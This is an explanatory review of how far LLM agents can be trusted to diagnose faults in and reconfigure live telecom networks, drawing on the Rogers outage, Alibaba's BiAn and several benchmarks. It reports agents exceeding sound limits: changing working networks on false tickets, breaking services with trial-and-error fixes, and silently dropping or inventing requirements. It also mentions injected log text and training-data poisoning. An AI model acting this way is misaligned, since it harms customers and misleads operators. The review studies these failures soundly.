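# Trustworthiness of language models and AI agents that operate live networks

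## How networks are operated and where language models now take part

Telecom operators, cloud companies and large enterprises run communication networks, and their engineers spend much of their time watching those networks, finding faults and changing settings. In the last few years, some of these organizations have started using large language models for this work. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that is trained on text and produces text, including plans, code and commands. Network teams usually use one to explain an alarm or answer an engineer's question. It can also draft a new setting for a router, and a program built around it can apply that setting to a live network, meaning one that carries real users' traffic rather than a simulator or test network. The trustworthiness of such a system, meaning whether anyone should rely on it, depends on the task and on what the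 system may change without human approval. Both are hard to judge without some idea of how a network works.

### The parts of a network and the work of running one

A phone reaches the network by radio. The antennas, base stations and control software that handle this link make up the radio access network, or RAN. A transport network of fibre links and routers carries traffic from the RAN to the core, where software checks who the subscriber is, sets up the connection and passes data on to the internet or to other operators. Much of this software now runs in data centres, some of them small sites close to users. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (Ameur, Mekrache and colleagues, 2026) divides mobile networks along the same lines and notes that each part has its own controllers, with their own interfaces for outside software. A fixed-line network uses cable or fibre in place of the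 radio and often shares the rest.

Every router and switch follows its configuration, the settings that determine how it forwards, filters or prioritises traffic. It also sends back measurements, logs and alarms, together called telemetry. In *NetAssistant*, Wang, Abhashkumar and colleagues (2024) counted 118 million error messages in one month from about 14,000 switches in one data centre of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Most of the faults cleared up by themselves, but engineers cannot easily tell which ones users will notice. The same engineers answer colleagues who suspect that the network has broken their application. Of 7,189 such on-call requests at ByteDance, 3,073 were about the state of the network and 2,196 were for a configuration change, such as adding an address to a firewall's list of permitted addresses.

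One wrong setting can disrupt an entire network, because routers pass information to each other and a fault in the core affects everyone behind it. The Canadian operator Rogers lost its whole network on 8 July 2022 after staff deleted a filter while cleaning up the configuration files of its distribution routers, which sit between the access networks and the core. According to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for the Canadian regulator, the distribution routers then flooded the core routers with routing information that the filter had been holding back. The core routers had no overload limit and crashed within minutes. Because mobile and fixed services shared that core, more than 12 million customers lost service, including emergency calls, and the outage lasted until the next morning.

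The deletion was part of the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade that Rogers had first rated as high-risk. Because the earlier phases had gone well, the company's risk-assessment algorithm lowered the rating to "Low", which removed the requirement for laboratory tests and senior approval. Once the core was down, remote engineers could not log in to the failed routers because the management network they needed ran over the same core. They had also made several other changes that night and did not know which one to undo. Finding the cause took about 14 hours. No LLM was involved, but a program with permission to edit router configurations can make the same deletion on many routers at once.

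### From scripts to closed loops

Operators have been automating parts of this work for about sixty years. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey led from the research arm of the equipment maker Nokia, begins with the control centre that AT&T opened in New York in 1962 to watch long-distance telephone traffic. Standard protocols for querying devices followed in the late 1980s, along with alarm thresholds, scripts and "if this, then that" rules. NASA, for instance, had a system that polled its network devices and applied such rules to adjust selected parameters. These rules handle only what their writers foresaw, so somebody has to retune them by hand when traffic or equipment changes.

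In the mid-2000s, engineers began moving decisions out of individual switches and into central controller programs, an approach known as software-defined networking. The best-known early example is Google's B4, which steers traffic across the company's private long-distance network. Engineers later added machine-learning models that classify traffic, predict delay on a path or propose a better route. These systems optimise well within one part of the network but are much weaker at work that spans the radio access network (RAN), transport and the core, so people still do most of the coordination between those parts.

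Such controllers all work in a closed loop, which means they measure the network, decide, act and measure again. For example, a controller might detect a congested link, move traffic off it and then check whether the congestion has gone. A script that restarts a server every night is open-loop, because it runs the same way whatever happens. Closed loops vary a lot in speed, and some in the RAN complete in under a second. For these, Zhang and colleagues prefer conventional controllers or compact learned models, with timing that engineers can bound. They place LLMs in slower, supervisory loops.

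Closed-loop systems without an LLM already carry out a large share of the actions on live networks. *Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a typical week at Alibaba Cloud, whose network joins 87 data centres, predefined rules and automated fixes resolve 2,377 anomalies and leave 202 for people. The cases left for an LLM are therefore those that the rules could not resolve.

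### Levels of autonomy

The telecom industry usually measures network autonomy on a scale that goes back to *Autonomous Networks* (2019), a white paper from TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers. The table paraphrases the scale's six levels from TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024).

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0, manual | Helps with monitoring; people carry out every task that responds to events |
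| 1, assisted | Runs particular repetitive subtasks that people have set up beforehand |
| 2, partial | Runs closed loops for certain units, in certain conditions, by fixed rules |
| 3, conditional | Senses changes as they happen and adjusts itself within certain parts of the network, under policies that can change as it runs |
| 4, high | Decides across several parts of the network, using prediction and continuous learning, with services and customer experience as the target |
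| 5, full | Runs closed loops across all services, all parts of the network (partners' included) and the whole life of a service |

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most here. iTecSpec's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*, a copy of a specification from the mobile standards body 3GPP, divides the work into execution, awareness, analysis, decision and the handling of intent. An intent states the outcome an operator wants, without the commands that achieve it. At Level 2 the system executes and people decide. At Level 3 people and the system share the decisions. At Level 4 the system decides alone and shares only the handling of intent with people. TM Forum expects generative AI to help at this point by turning a customer's plain-language request into a formal intent that machines can process.

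More than a dozen operators have pledged to aim for Level 4 in several parts of their networks between 2025 and 2027. But in *Navigating autonomous networks*, a survey by IBM, which sells automation to operators, only 6% of operators reported having a highly autonomous network.

Zhang and colleagues argue that TM Forum's levels mostly track how much control people have delegated, not how well the system reasons or how much it knows. A system's authority is the set of changes it may make to the network without further approval. B4 acts by itself within a fixed scope, though its method is plain optimisation. An LLM assistant that drafts configuration changes can draw on manuals, tickets and past incidents and still have no authority. Adopting a more capable model does not move an operator up the scale unless people also delegate more decisions, which they can do even with a rather poor model.

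### What a language model adds and how an agent works

Older automation works on counters and alarm codes, but much of what an engineer needs during a fault is written in prose. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) lists sources such as work orders, manuals, notes attached to software changes, and handover messages between shifts. An LLM can take all of these as input together with the logs. It can also interpret informal requests. Users at ByteDance write things like "US Redis service is lagging", or name a city when the engineers' records contain only a zone code. However, LLMs can hallucinate, producing output that reads well but is false or has no basis in the data given.

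An LLM by itself only produces text. To act on a network, it must be part of an agent, a program in which an LLM chooses steps and calls tools to reach a goal. A tool is a function the agent can call, for example to read a router's state or apply a configuration. The program gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model writes a plan and then a request to call one tool, with the necessary details, such as the router's name. Ordinary code runs the tool and adds the result, called the observation, to the model's input. The model uses the observation to choose the next step, and the cycle repeats until it produces a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of steps. The model can act on the network only through the tools that people have chosen to provide.

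Two protocols have become common ways to connect such systems. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect LLM applications to tools and data. Before MCP, each pairing of agent and tool usually needed its own connector. An MCP server, such as one in front of a router-management system, lists its tools with a text description and the required inputs for each. The agent's program fetches the list, passes it to the model and forwards the model's chosen call to the server. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, connects agents to each other. One agent publishes a description of its skills, and another sends it a task and receives progress reports and results. For example, a RAN agent could use A2A to query another supplier's transport agent about whether a slow link explains the RAN's dropped calls.

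MCP and A2A carry messages, but neither tests whether a proposed change to a router is safe. Ameur and colleagues add that earlier surveys of agent protocols and their security covered little of how telecom networks work, so an operator who adopts either protocol still has to fit it to existing control systems.

### One fault ticket, step by step

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba published the log of a real incident. At 01:08 monitoring reported heavy packet loss in a data centre. Two minutes later a ticket opened for the link between core routers B2 and A1, which was flapping (repeatedly going up and down). The link from B3 to A1 was also flapping, and B2 soon stopped responding. The engineers first suspected a recent service update and spent a few minutes ruling it out. At 01:26 they settled on B2 as the cause and sent test traffic to confirm it. By 01:30 they had isolated the router.

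Suppose the ticket had gone to an agent that could choose its own steps to find the faulty device. It might plan to check alarms first, then recent changes, then the neighbours. It calls one tool to fetch alarms for A1, B2 and B3, and finds that B2 has the most and no longer responds. It calls another to fetch the change history, which shows that the update went through without trouble. It then requests a trace through B2, and the result also suggests that B2 is at fault. So far, every tool has only read from the network, though the trace adds a little test traffic. The next sensible step is to isolate B2, which requires a tool that can write to the network. The agent either has permission to call that tool or hands a proposal to an engineer.

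Alibaba's own system, BiAn, stops well short of that step, and it does not plan freely either. Its builders tried free planning early on and found that the agents repeated actions in loops, failed to stop, or piled up so much text that their performance fell. BiAn now has fixed roles that copy the engineers' own procedure:

1. LLM agents summarise the output of 11 monitoring tools for each suspect device.
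2. Seven further agents each check a device for one kind of trouble, such as congestion or flapping.
3. Another agent gives every suspect a score for how likely it is to be the culprit, with the scores adding up to 1.
4. If the scores come out too close, BiAn keeps the strongest suspects, adds the network's layout and the order of events, and scores them again.

BiAn runs the last scoring three times, because an LLM can give different answers to the same input, and then averages the ranks instead of the scores. In the paper's example, two devices score 0.6 and 0.3 in the first run, 0.5 and 0.4 in the second, and 0.2 and 0.7 in the third. Averaging the scores gives 0.43 and 0.47, so the outlier in the third run puts the second device first. Averaging the ranks gives 1.33 and 1.67, which keeps the first device on top.

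In a replay of the incident, BiAn ranked B2 first and B3 second in 28 seconds. The paper compares this with the engineers' 22 minutes, which slightly favors BiAn. Those 22 minutes run from the first alert to the end of the repair, and the log shows about 17 minutes between the opening of the ticket and the naming of B2. The replay also started with alerts that took several minutes to arrive during the incident, but the gap is large even after allowing for these differences.

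### What is running in late 2026

Surveys differ widely on how far telecom operators have adopted AI agents. In a survey by Google Cloud, which sells the technology, 56% of telecom executives said their companies use AI agents in production (PYMNTS, *More Than Half of Telecoms Run AI Agents in Production*). Yet Pearce (2026), in *Deploying agentic AI in live networks*, introduces a September industry panel on why an index of operators found so few genuinely agentic systems in production anywhere. Both findings can be true, because the first includes agents that handle billing queries and don't operate the network. *Agentic AI in telecoms*, a 2026 analyst's view from STL Partners, places live agents in areas such as billing and field maintenance, not in real-time network operations. Yigit, Attwood and Gabriel (2026), in another analyst firm's study, *Telco AI Readiness Index*, find every operator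 committed to AI but struggling to put it into operation at scale.

The published evidence on what LLMs do in network operations is best for diagnosis, though nearly all of it comes from the companies that built the systems. ByteDance's NetAssistant is a chatbot for employees who suspect a network problem. The LLM has a small role in it. A search step picks about ten likely diagnostic workflows from more than a hundred, and the LLM chooses the one that fits what the user typed. Network engineers wrote the workflows beforehand, and ordinary software runs them. If the request is unclear, the chatbot asks the user to choose or to fill in what is missing.

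ByteDance reports that the chatbot removed around 50% to 90% of daily on-call requests in July and August 2023. A request counts as removed when someone consults the chatbot and then does not call an engineer, so the figure may include a few people who gave up. About one in ten of the chatbot's "network problem" verdicts was wrong. Missed faults were rare, at most 1.25% in any month, and mostly came from places that the monitoring did not cover. These figures describe the whole service, which started in 2020 with a smaller kind of neural network that the LLM later replaced, so it is hard to tell from them how much the LLM itself contributed. Wang and colleagues at ByteDance found LLMs poor at diagnostic logic and at handling live monitoring data, but their model had 13 billion parameters, which was small even then, so this finding is probably out of date.

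BiAn gives its LLMs much more to do. After BiAn had run in Alibaba's network for ten months, engineers using it found the root cause 20.5% faster on average than engineers without it, and 55.2% faster in high-risk incidents. The comparison, which the paper describes as not perfectly fair, used different people of similar skill on the same incidents. On 357 past incidents, BiAn's first choice was the right device 95.5% of the time, against 86.3% for an existing tool that picks the device with the most alerts. In high-risk incidents, BiAn's accuracy fell below 90%. Engineers therefore saved the most time where its ranking was least reliable, which is a good argument for Alibaba's rule that engineers make the final decision. BiAn also assumes a single faulty device per incident, and it cannot find faults that raise no alert. With four other leading models of the time, its accuracy stayed between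 93.2% and 95.7%, which suggests that much of the accuracy comes from the fixed procedure.

The use of LLMs to draft changes is further behind. They can write router configurations from a plain-language request or translate them from one manufacturer's format to another's, but the examples Zhang and colleagues collect are mostly benchmarks and research prototypes. When a draft is intended for a live network, it goes through the same checks and approvals as a change a person wrote.

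Execution is the rarest use. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the available evidence does not yet support giving LLM agents direct authority over a live network from end to end, and in the designs they reviewed, approval stays outside the model. Bilal and colleagues, who reviewed 185 works on such agents, found the evidence fairly strong for systems that only read and diagnose, and much less complete for those that change configurations or run closed loops. Some systems come closer to acting, among them Meta's Confucius, which runs engineers' procedures in production, and Deutsche Telekom's agents for its radio network. Diagnosis and action also overlap more than these categories imply. A NetAssistant workflow can include a step that pauses a service on a switch to check whether it was causing an overload. An engineer wrote that step in advance, but an LLM matches the user's question to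 the workflow.

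## What makes a network agent trustworthy

An engineer can ignore BiAn's ranking of suspect devices, but an agent with permission to isolate the top suspect acts on its own ranking even when it is wrong, so it needs to meet a higher standard. Trustworthiness means the properties that justify relying on a system for a given task with a given authority. Trust is the reliance itself, and people can trust a system that does not deserve it. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, defines the term as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. Verification matters a lot to an operator because an agent that has never caused an outage may never have faced a hard case.

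### Trust, accuracy, security and automation

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) calls what people expect a system to do a contract, and argues that they should state it explicitly. For example, "BiAn finds the faulty device when a single device has failed and raised alerts" and "the device BiAn names is safe to isolate" are separate contracts, and evidence for the first does little to support the second. The paper calls trust warranted when it depends on the system's real ability to keep the contract. To test this, it suggests measuring how much people trust a system, making the system worse, and measuring again. If engineers approved a weakened agent's proposals as readily as before, their trust was based on something other than its ability, such as its dashboard or fluent prose.

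Past success can mislead in a similar way. At Rogers, five smooth phases lowered the risk rating, but they could not have tested the deletion, which came only in the sixth.

Accuracy is a narrower property than trustworthiness. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is right only half the time but whose errors follow a pattern that users can learn. A fault finder that always recognised cut fibres and always misjudged software faults would be useful for finding cut fibres. Engineers would find it harder to rely on one that was right 95% of the time but whose failures they could not predict.

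The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines security as resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts. Even perfect security would not have prevented the Rogers outage, which happened because authorised staff, not an attacker, made a change that the routers accepted. The degree of automation is also weak evidence of trustworthiness. A script that restarts a server every night needs no human help, but it will also restart the server in the middle of an upgrade.

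### The seven European requirements

An expert group wrote the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) for AI of every kind. Ericsson, which makes network equipment, adopted them the same year. The first six rows of the table draw mainly on Ericsson's *Trustworthy AI* (2023), which applies the guidelines to telecom. That paper leaves out accountability, so the last row, which covers it, applies the Commission's wording to a network.

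| Requirement | What it means for a network |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Engineers can notice a bad decision and step in through the tools they already use, for example by switching to a function without AI |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system copes with errors and attacks, and hands control to a person when it cannot decide or its decision falls outside set bounds |
| Privacy and data governance | The operator collects only the subscriber data it needs, controls and logs access to it, and erases it afterwards |
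| Transparency | Engineers can find out why the system acted, for example why it tilted an antenna down |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | A model that learned from some regions' traffic does not give other regions worse service |
| Societal and environmental well-being | The operator weighs the energy that training uses, and any risk to a service people depend on, against the benefits |
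| Accountability | Someone answers for the outcome, auditors can examine the data and design, and people whom the system harms can seek redress |

These requirements apply to a chatbot that answers billing questions as much as to an agent that edits router filters. They give an operator a good list of things to check, but they do not specify how much authority an agent should have. Oversight, for instance, cannot always mean that a person approves each action, because, as Ericsson notes, AI that tunes the radio in a base station works far too fast for that. The Commission's guidelines also accept oversight in which people supervise a running system or keep overall command of it.

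### What older machine learning allowed engineers to assume

Ericsson's *Trustworthy AI for Telecom Systems*, a later white paper, separates "traditional" machine learning from LLMs and agents. Traditional models take structured data of one type, and engineers choose which features the models use. One example is a learned controller for remote antenna tilt. Tilting an antenna down gives a stronger signal and more capacity over a smaller area, while tilting it up covers more ground with less capacity. The controller reads measurements such as signal strength, interference and throughput, then chooses to tilt up, tilt down or make no change. Engineers can add a simple rule that blocks dangerous angles.

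Engineers can also test the model quite systematically. In an invariance test, they change the input in a way that should not affect the output, and check that it doesn't. For example, renaming a cell should not change a congestion forecast. In a directional expectation test, they make a change that should move the output in a known direction, such as adding traffic, which should raise the forecast. The attacks on such models are also familiar. An attacker might poison the training data, alter an input slightly to flip the result, or send many queries to copy the model or recover its training data. Each attack requires some access to the data or the model, which engineers can restrict.

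Free text makes the invariance test much harder to complete, because testers can sample the wordings of a request but can't list them all. "Take traffic off B2, then upgrade it" and "drain B2 before the upgrade" should produce the same plan, but changing "before" to "after" reverses the order of the steps. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested 15 models on customer-service and general-assistant tasks, with five paraphrases of each instruction and, in separate runs, tools that failed at random. Most models coped well with the tool failures, but many were sensitive to changes in wording. Network tasks might give different results, but engineers write tickets in at least as many ways as customers write requests.

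The outputs of an agent are just as hard to list. An agent that makes ten calls, each to one of ten tools, has ten billion possible sequences, not counting the router names and settings in each call. It may also choose a different sequence the next time it gets the same input. Operators often do not know what text the LLM learned from, so they cannot check whether that text resembles the data from their own network. The LLM also receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so a sentence in a log, unlike a number in a throughput field, can act as a command.

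An agent's errors also spread further than a forecasting model's. A wrong congestion forecast has no effect on the network until somebody uses it, but an agent's wrong conclusion becomes part of the input to its next step. Once the agent acts on that conclusion, the network changes, and later measurements include the effects of the mistake. Ericsson still applies the 2019 guidelines to such systems, but calls trustworthiness a moving target that needs new techniques.

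### Matching authority to what a system can infer and verify

Zhang and colleagues connect these problems to authority, saying that autonomy is trustworthy when what a system can infer, what it can verify and what it is allowed to execute all match. In the Alibaba incident, for example, an agent might infer from the alarms that router B2 is faulty. If its tools can also confirm that B2 fails a test and that the other routers have room for B2's traffic, permission to isolate B2 fits the evidence. If no tool can report the spare capacity, the agent should only propose the change, even though its inference is just as good.

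The same survey compares systems on five axes. The table lists the steps on each axis from left to right.

| Axis | Steps |
|---|---|
| Decision logic: how the system chooses | D0 fixed rules; D1 explicit policies or optimisation; D2 learned policies; D3 planning that compares alternatives several steps ahead |
| Adaptability: how its behaviour changes | A0 fixed; A1 settings that people tune; A2 periodic updates from data; A3 continuous self-adaptation within limits |
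| Knowledge: what it has to work with | K0 raw measurements; K1 a structured picture of the current network; K2 models of how the network behaves; K3 outside or cross-domain knowledge, such as past incidents and the limits of its own models |
| Control delegation: who decides on changes | C0 people choose and approve every substantive action; C1 the system proposes and a person approves; C2 it handles routine work within guardrails and escalates the rest; C3 it acts across a broader scope without approval for each action; C4 it governs itself within a declared domain, under high-level human intent |
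| Interface: how people and other systems deal with it | I0 device commands; I1 central tools and programming interfaces; I2 intents; I3 conversation with explanations |

An agent moves from advising to executing mostly between C1 and C2 on the control delegation axis, where a person stops approving each routine change. Zhang and colleagues call the power to approve a proposal for the live network "commit authority". Even Meta's Confucius, which they place at C2, lacks this authority and must pass checks before a step that may change the network.

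Their scores for two systems show why one scale is not enough. They rate BiAn higher than Google's traffic controller B4 on decision logic (D2 against D1), knowledge (K3 against K2) and interface (I3 against I1), equal on adaptability (both A1), and two steps lower on authority (C0 against C2). B4's greater authority is sensible because it optimises explicit objectives over an explicit model within a fixed scope, so engineers can check its decisions more easily.

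A higher step is not always better. Zhang and colleagues point out that an optimiser can be easier to audit than a learned policy, and that a formal intent can be safer than a chat when a request is ambiguous. They also warn that rollback and escalation limit the damage from a bad decision but cannot make up for poor knowledge of the network. The scores are approximate judgments, and the framework has no pass mark. An operator can use it to see that an agent has more authority than its verification supports, but still has to decide how much evidence is enough for a particular change.

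### "It diagnoses correctly, so let it repair"

This argument is tempting now that agents have become good at diagnosis. It rests on three premises:

1. The agent will correctly diagnose the faults it meets.
2. A correct diagnosis leads to a correct repair.
3. The repair will not break anything else.

The first premise has become much better supported within a year. In *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (2025), larger models were better at detecting network problems but still struggled to locate or explain them. In *FaulT-Bench* (2026), a different and possibly easier test, three agents averaged between 0.91 and 0.94 out of 1 on 80 scenarios with a real fault and an accurate ticket. They did about as well when the ticket named the wrong device or cause.

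However, when a fault exists, an agent that believes the ticket without checking can reach the same answer as one that checks it. *FaulT-Bench* could distinguish the two only when the ticket reported a fault that did not exist. Such tickets are likely in practice, since people often suspect the network when their application slows down. An agent that believed one would write a wrong report or, if it had permission to make repairs, change a working network.

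Evidence on the second premise is mixed. Agents in *FaulT-Bench* proposed mostly correct repairs, with average scores of about 0.90 to 0.95. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros et al., 2026) reports much worse results for nine models on 231 misconfigured networks. The models often restored part of the network but rarely fixed everything, and they did worse as networks and configurations grew. In *SREGym* (2026), which covers site reliability engineering (the work of keeping online services running), agents that had correctly diagnosed a failure repaired it 68% to 89% of the time.

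*SREGym* also reports that agents fixed the failure 22% to 62% of the time after a wrong first diagnosis, which seems to favour giving them repair rights. Sometimes they recognised a symptom and applied a remedy that worked without finding the cause. At other times they detected that the failure persisted, revised the diagnosis and tried again. Such trial and error is fine on a test system, but on a live network the failed attempts affect customers.

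The third premise is the weakest. Protogeros et al. found that the models' fixes frequently broke something that had worked before. In *SRE-Marathon* (2026), which tests agents on long runs with many faults, no method scored above 0.024 on repair while the faults were active. Four agent designs made the service's degradation worse with one model and reduced it with another. A good diagnosis score would not have predicted this difference, although the benchmark tests online services rather than routers, and stronger models have come out since.

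An operator may be right to trust only one of two agents that diagnose equally well. Suppose each names the correct device in 95 of 100 incidents. One passes the name to an engineer, who catches any mistake, and the other isolates the device immediately. The second agent saves the time the engineer would have taken when it is right, but a wrong diagnosis takes a healthy router out of service while the faulty one keeps dropping packets. If a correct isolation saves *s* minutes of disruption and a wrong one adds *h* minutes, the second agent reduces total disruption only if 0.95*s* is greater than 0.05*h*, or *h* is less than 19*s*.

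If a correct isolation saves five minutes, a wrong one can lose up to 95 minutes on average before the first agent becomes the better choice. A data centre with plenty of spare routers may lose far less than that. But a single day-long outage would cancel the time saved by 288 correct isolations, without counting the effect on customers. A fast rollback, or a rule that the agent may isolate only one router at a time, lowers *h* and may help more than another percentage point of accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues similarly conclude from their own tests that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable working on its own.

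### The cost of demanding too much

People who want to delegate more can reply that no human engineer meets this kind of standard either. Nobody can prove that an engineer will never delete the wrong filter, and staff at Rogers did so during a planned upgrade. Waiting for a person also leaves customers without service while an engineer reads the evidence. Jacovi and colleagues describe how too much trust leads to misuse of a system and too little leads to disuse. When a system has to act faster than people can react, requiring a person to approve every action amounts to a ban. For such cases, Ericsson suggests using ordinary code to check and limit the agent's actions.

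An operator should compare an agent with the people and scripts that do the job now, on the same incidents, including any harm caused by delay. Requiring zero errors would rule out much of the conventional automation that already clears most of Alibaba's anomalies.

An agent that performs as well as an engineer on average should not automatically get the same permissions. An engineer usually works on a few devices at a time, can explain a decision to colleagues and can be held responsible for it. Copies of an agent share the same model, so the same misunderstanding can affect many routers within seconds. Comparisons between agents and engineers should therefore include their worst mistakes as well as their average results. An agent might qualify to restart a single port long before it qualifies to edit the filters on every core router.

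## Whether the agent does what the operator asked

People have to agree on what a request meant before they can compare an agent's mistakes with an engineer's. Suppose an operator writes "keep backup traffic off the Paris link during the day". The agent has to turn this into a goal that a program can check, such as "no packet from the backup servers crosses link 7 between 08:00 and 18:00", and then write commands for the routers. The routers combine those commands with their existing settings and what other routers announce to determine where the traffic goes.

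The meaning can change at every step. There may be two Paris links, and "during the day" has no fixed hours. If nobody told the model which servers do the backups, it may invent an address range. It may also copy a correct address wrongly into a command. Even when each command looks right, an older setting can override a new one, so the routers accept every command but still send the backups through Paris. Some agents write commands directly from the request, so engineers have no written goal to compare with it.

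### One request, two configurations

A better model would not remove all of these problems, because some requests really do have two meanings. Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation*, give an example from routing between networks. Networks tell each other which addresses they can reach by sending announcements called routes. A router filters routes with a route map, an ordered list of rules, and applies only the first rule that matches. The route map in the example has three rules:

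1. Block routes that have passed through certain other networks.
2. Block routes to certain address ranges.
3. Permit routes with an internal priority of 300.

It blocks everything else. An engineer now asks for a rule that permits routes to 100.0.0.0/16 if they carry the tag 300:3 and sets their metric to 55. A neighbouring network uses the metric to choose between several ways in. The engineer does not mention the existing rules, so the new rule could go above or below them. The order matters for a tagged route that has passed through network 32, because rule 1 blocks such routes.

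| Reading of the request | Order of the rules | Tagged route through network 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Permit these routes whatever the old rules say | New rule, 1, 2, 3 | Permitted, with metric 55 |
| Permit these routes unless an old rule blocks them | 1, 2, 3, new rule | Blocked |

The order also affects a tagged route with priority 300 that rules 1 and 2 let through. Both configurations permit the route, but only the first sets its metric to 55, because in the second, rule 3 matches before the new rule.

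Overlapping rules like these are common in some networks. Mondal and colleagues found that 37.7% of 11,088 access control lists (ordered rules that permit or block packets) at a university had rules that matched the same packet but treated it differently. The share falls to 18.6% when pairs in which one rule covers a narrower case of the other are excluded. Only 2 of the university's 169 route maps had overlapping rules, compared with 140 of 800 at a large cloud provider.

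The prototype, Clarify, has the user settle where a new rule belongs among the existing ones. An LLM writes the rule without seeing the others, along with a formal description of what it should do. The user reads the description, and an ordinary analysis program checks the rule against it. The program then looks for a route that two placements of the rule would treat differently and shows it to the user, who chooses the correct result. Each answer can rule out half of the remaining positions, so a list with 100 overlapping rules would need at most seven questions.

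The prototype does not yet implement this halving and compares only the top and bottom of the list. A test with three routers and 14 route maps took 17 questions, and GPT-4 wrote every rule correctly. Mondal and colleagues call the work a toy demonstration. The same LLM writes both the rule and the description, so if it misreads the request in the same way both times, the automatic check will pass and only the user can catch the error. Clarify's questions also cover only where a rule goes, so they would not settle which of two customers with the same name the engineer meant.

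### Requests that an agent should send back

Some requests have no correct translation. In *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?*, Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury (2026) gave ten small open models 716 requests to place a service on a cluster of six machines, four at the network's edge and two in the cloud. The models had to turn each request into service-level objectives (SLOs), which are measurable requirements such as "at least 4 CPU cores". The correct answer was an empty list for the 195 requests that were ambiguous, contradictory, garbled or not supported by the system.

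The best setup rejected 191 of the 195. With only instructions, and no worked examples or step-by-step reasoning, the models rejected from none to 80%. Across all models and setups, 43% of the answers to invalid requests still contained requirements. Most often the model kept one readable part, such as where to run the service, and dropped the rest without saying so. In 363 answers to contradictory requests, the models wrote down both halves of the contradiction.

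Models also added requirements to valid requests. When asked to place a service and keep processor use below 40%, one model added that the service must run at the network edge. In the best setups, about 1% of answers contained an invented requirement or a value that neither the request nor the network data supported.

The researchers then rewrote the requests the way busy people write, adding background sentences, changing the order or turning them into a hurried list full of typos. The rejection rate for invalid requests fell in 15 of 16 setups, by up to 18.8 percentage points. Friendly opening and closing sentences made garbled requests look normal, while reordering and lists hid contradictions. All of these models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and larger ones may well refuse more reliably. But small models appeal to operators, who can run them without sending monitoring data to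 a cloud company.

Ordinary code can catch some of the gaps. In *Semantic Routing Framework for Multi-Domain Telecom Intent-Based Networking* (2026), a small language model only chooses the template that fits a request. Fixed code then extracts the values and reports any missing field, so no model can make one up. However, if the model chooses the wrong template, the result will still be well-formed but wrong, and someone has to write a template for every kind of request.

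### From a clear goal to working routers

*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether agents can carry out a clear request. Earlier tests provided little evidence on this. NetConfEval, a 2024 benchmark, mostly compared a model's written answers with prepared ones, and no network reacted to what the model wrote. NetArena, a later benchmark, let agents act, but on a single router.

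Liu and colleagues built small networks in an emulator, a program that runs manufacturers' router software without the hardware. The agent receives a description of the network and a list of goals in plain language. It has 20 turns, and in each it can read configurations, apply commands, run a diagnostic command, wait, or submit its work. Afterwards, hidden tests run diagnostic commands on the routers to check, for example, whether traffic to a certain address leaves through the right link. The agent can pass with any commands that produce the right behaviour.

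The tasks come from manuals, public tutorials and community exercises. An LLM turned them into 96 templates, people reviewed the results, and the team ran a reference solution for each in the emulator. Each template produced five tasks with different addresses, names and settings, which makes a memorised answer less useful. Four models tried all 480 tasks once with "thinking", in which the model reasons at length before it acts, and once without, for a total of 3,840 runs.

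One successful run shows why an agent has to check the traffic as well as the commands. Four routers, Core, Aria, Brick and Eason, formed a ring. They used RIP, an old protocol that picks the path with the fewest hops and treats 16 hops as unreachable. Traffic for one address range had to enter Core from Brick's side, so the agent added five hops to that range in Core's announcements to Aria. Eason was not supposed to reach another range, so the agent added 16 hops to that one in the same announcements. Core accepted the second command but silently discarded the five added hops, because both commands used the same interface and direction.

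The agent found the problem when it looked at the routing tables. Aria was still using its direct link to Core for the first range, and Eason could still reach the second range through Brick. The agent restored the first penalty, moved the block to Eason and tested all the goals again. It submitted on turn 19.

| Model | Thinking | Mean test score | Tasks fully passed | Submitted wrong work | Submitted without configuring |
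|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 0.337 | 4.6% | 12.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 0.457 | 9.4% | 46.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 0.656 | 23.3% | 37.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 0.728 | 42.1% | 40.0% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Off | 0.914 | 65.6% | 14.8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | On | 0.933 | 79.4% | 7.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Off | 0.961 | 85.2% | 3.3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | On | 0.862 | 73.8% | 9.8% | 7.9% |

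DeepSeek V4 Pro without thinking scored highest, at 0.961, but fully passed only 85.2% of the tasks. The score is the share of tests passed in each task, averaged over all tasks, while a full pass requires passing every test in a task. In the 71 tasks it failed, the model therefore still passed about 74% of the tests on average. The full-pass rate usually matters more to an operator, because a network with every connection up but one filter missing would score well, and one missing filter took down Rogers's whole network.

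In about 55 of those 71 failures, the agent ran out of turns before submitting its work. In the other 16 or so, or 3.3% of all runs, it submitted wrong work. When it did submit, the work was right about 96% of the time. More turns might therefore raise the pass rate, and an operator could treat a run without a submission as a failure and undo it. Qwen3-8B with thinking, however, submitted wrong work almost five times as often as correct work.

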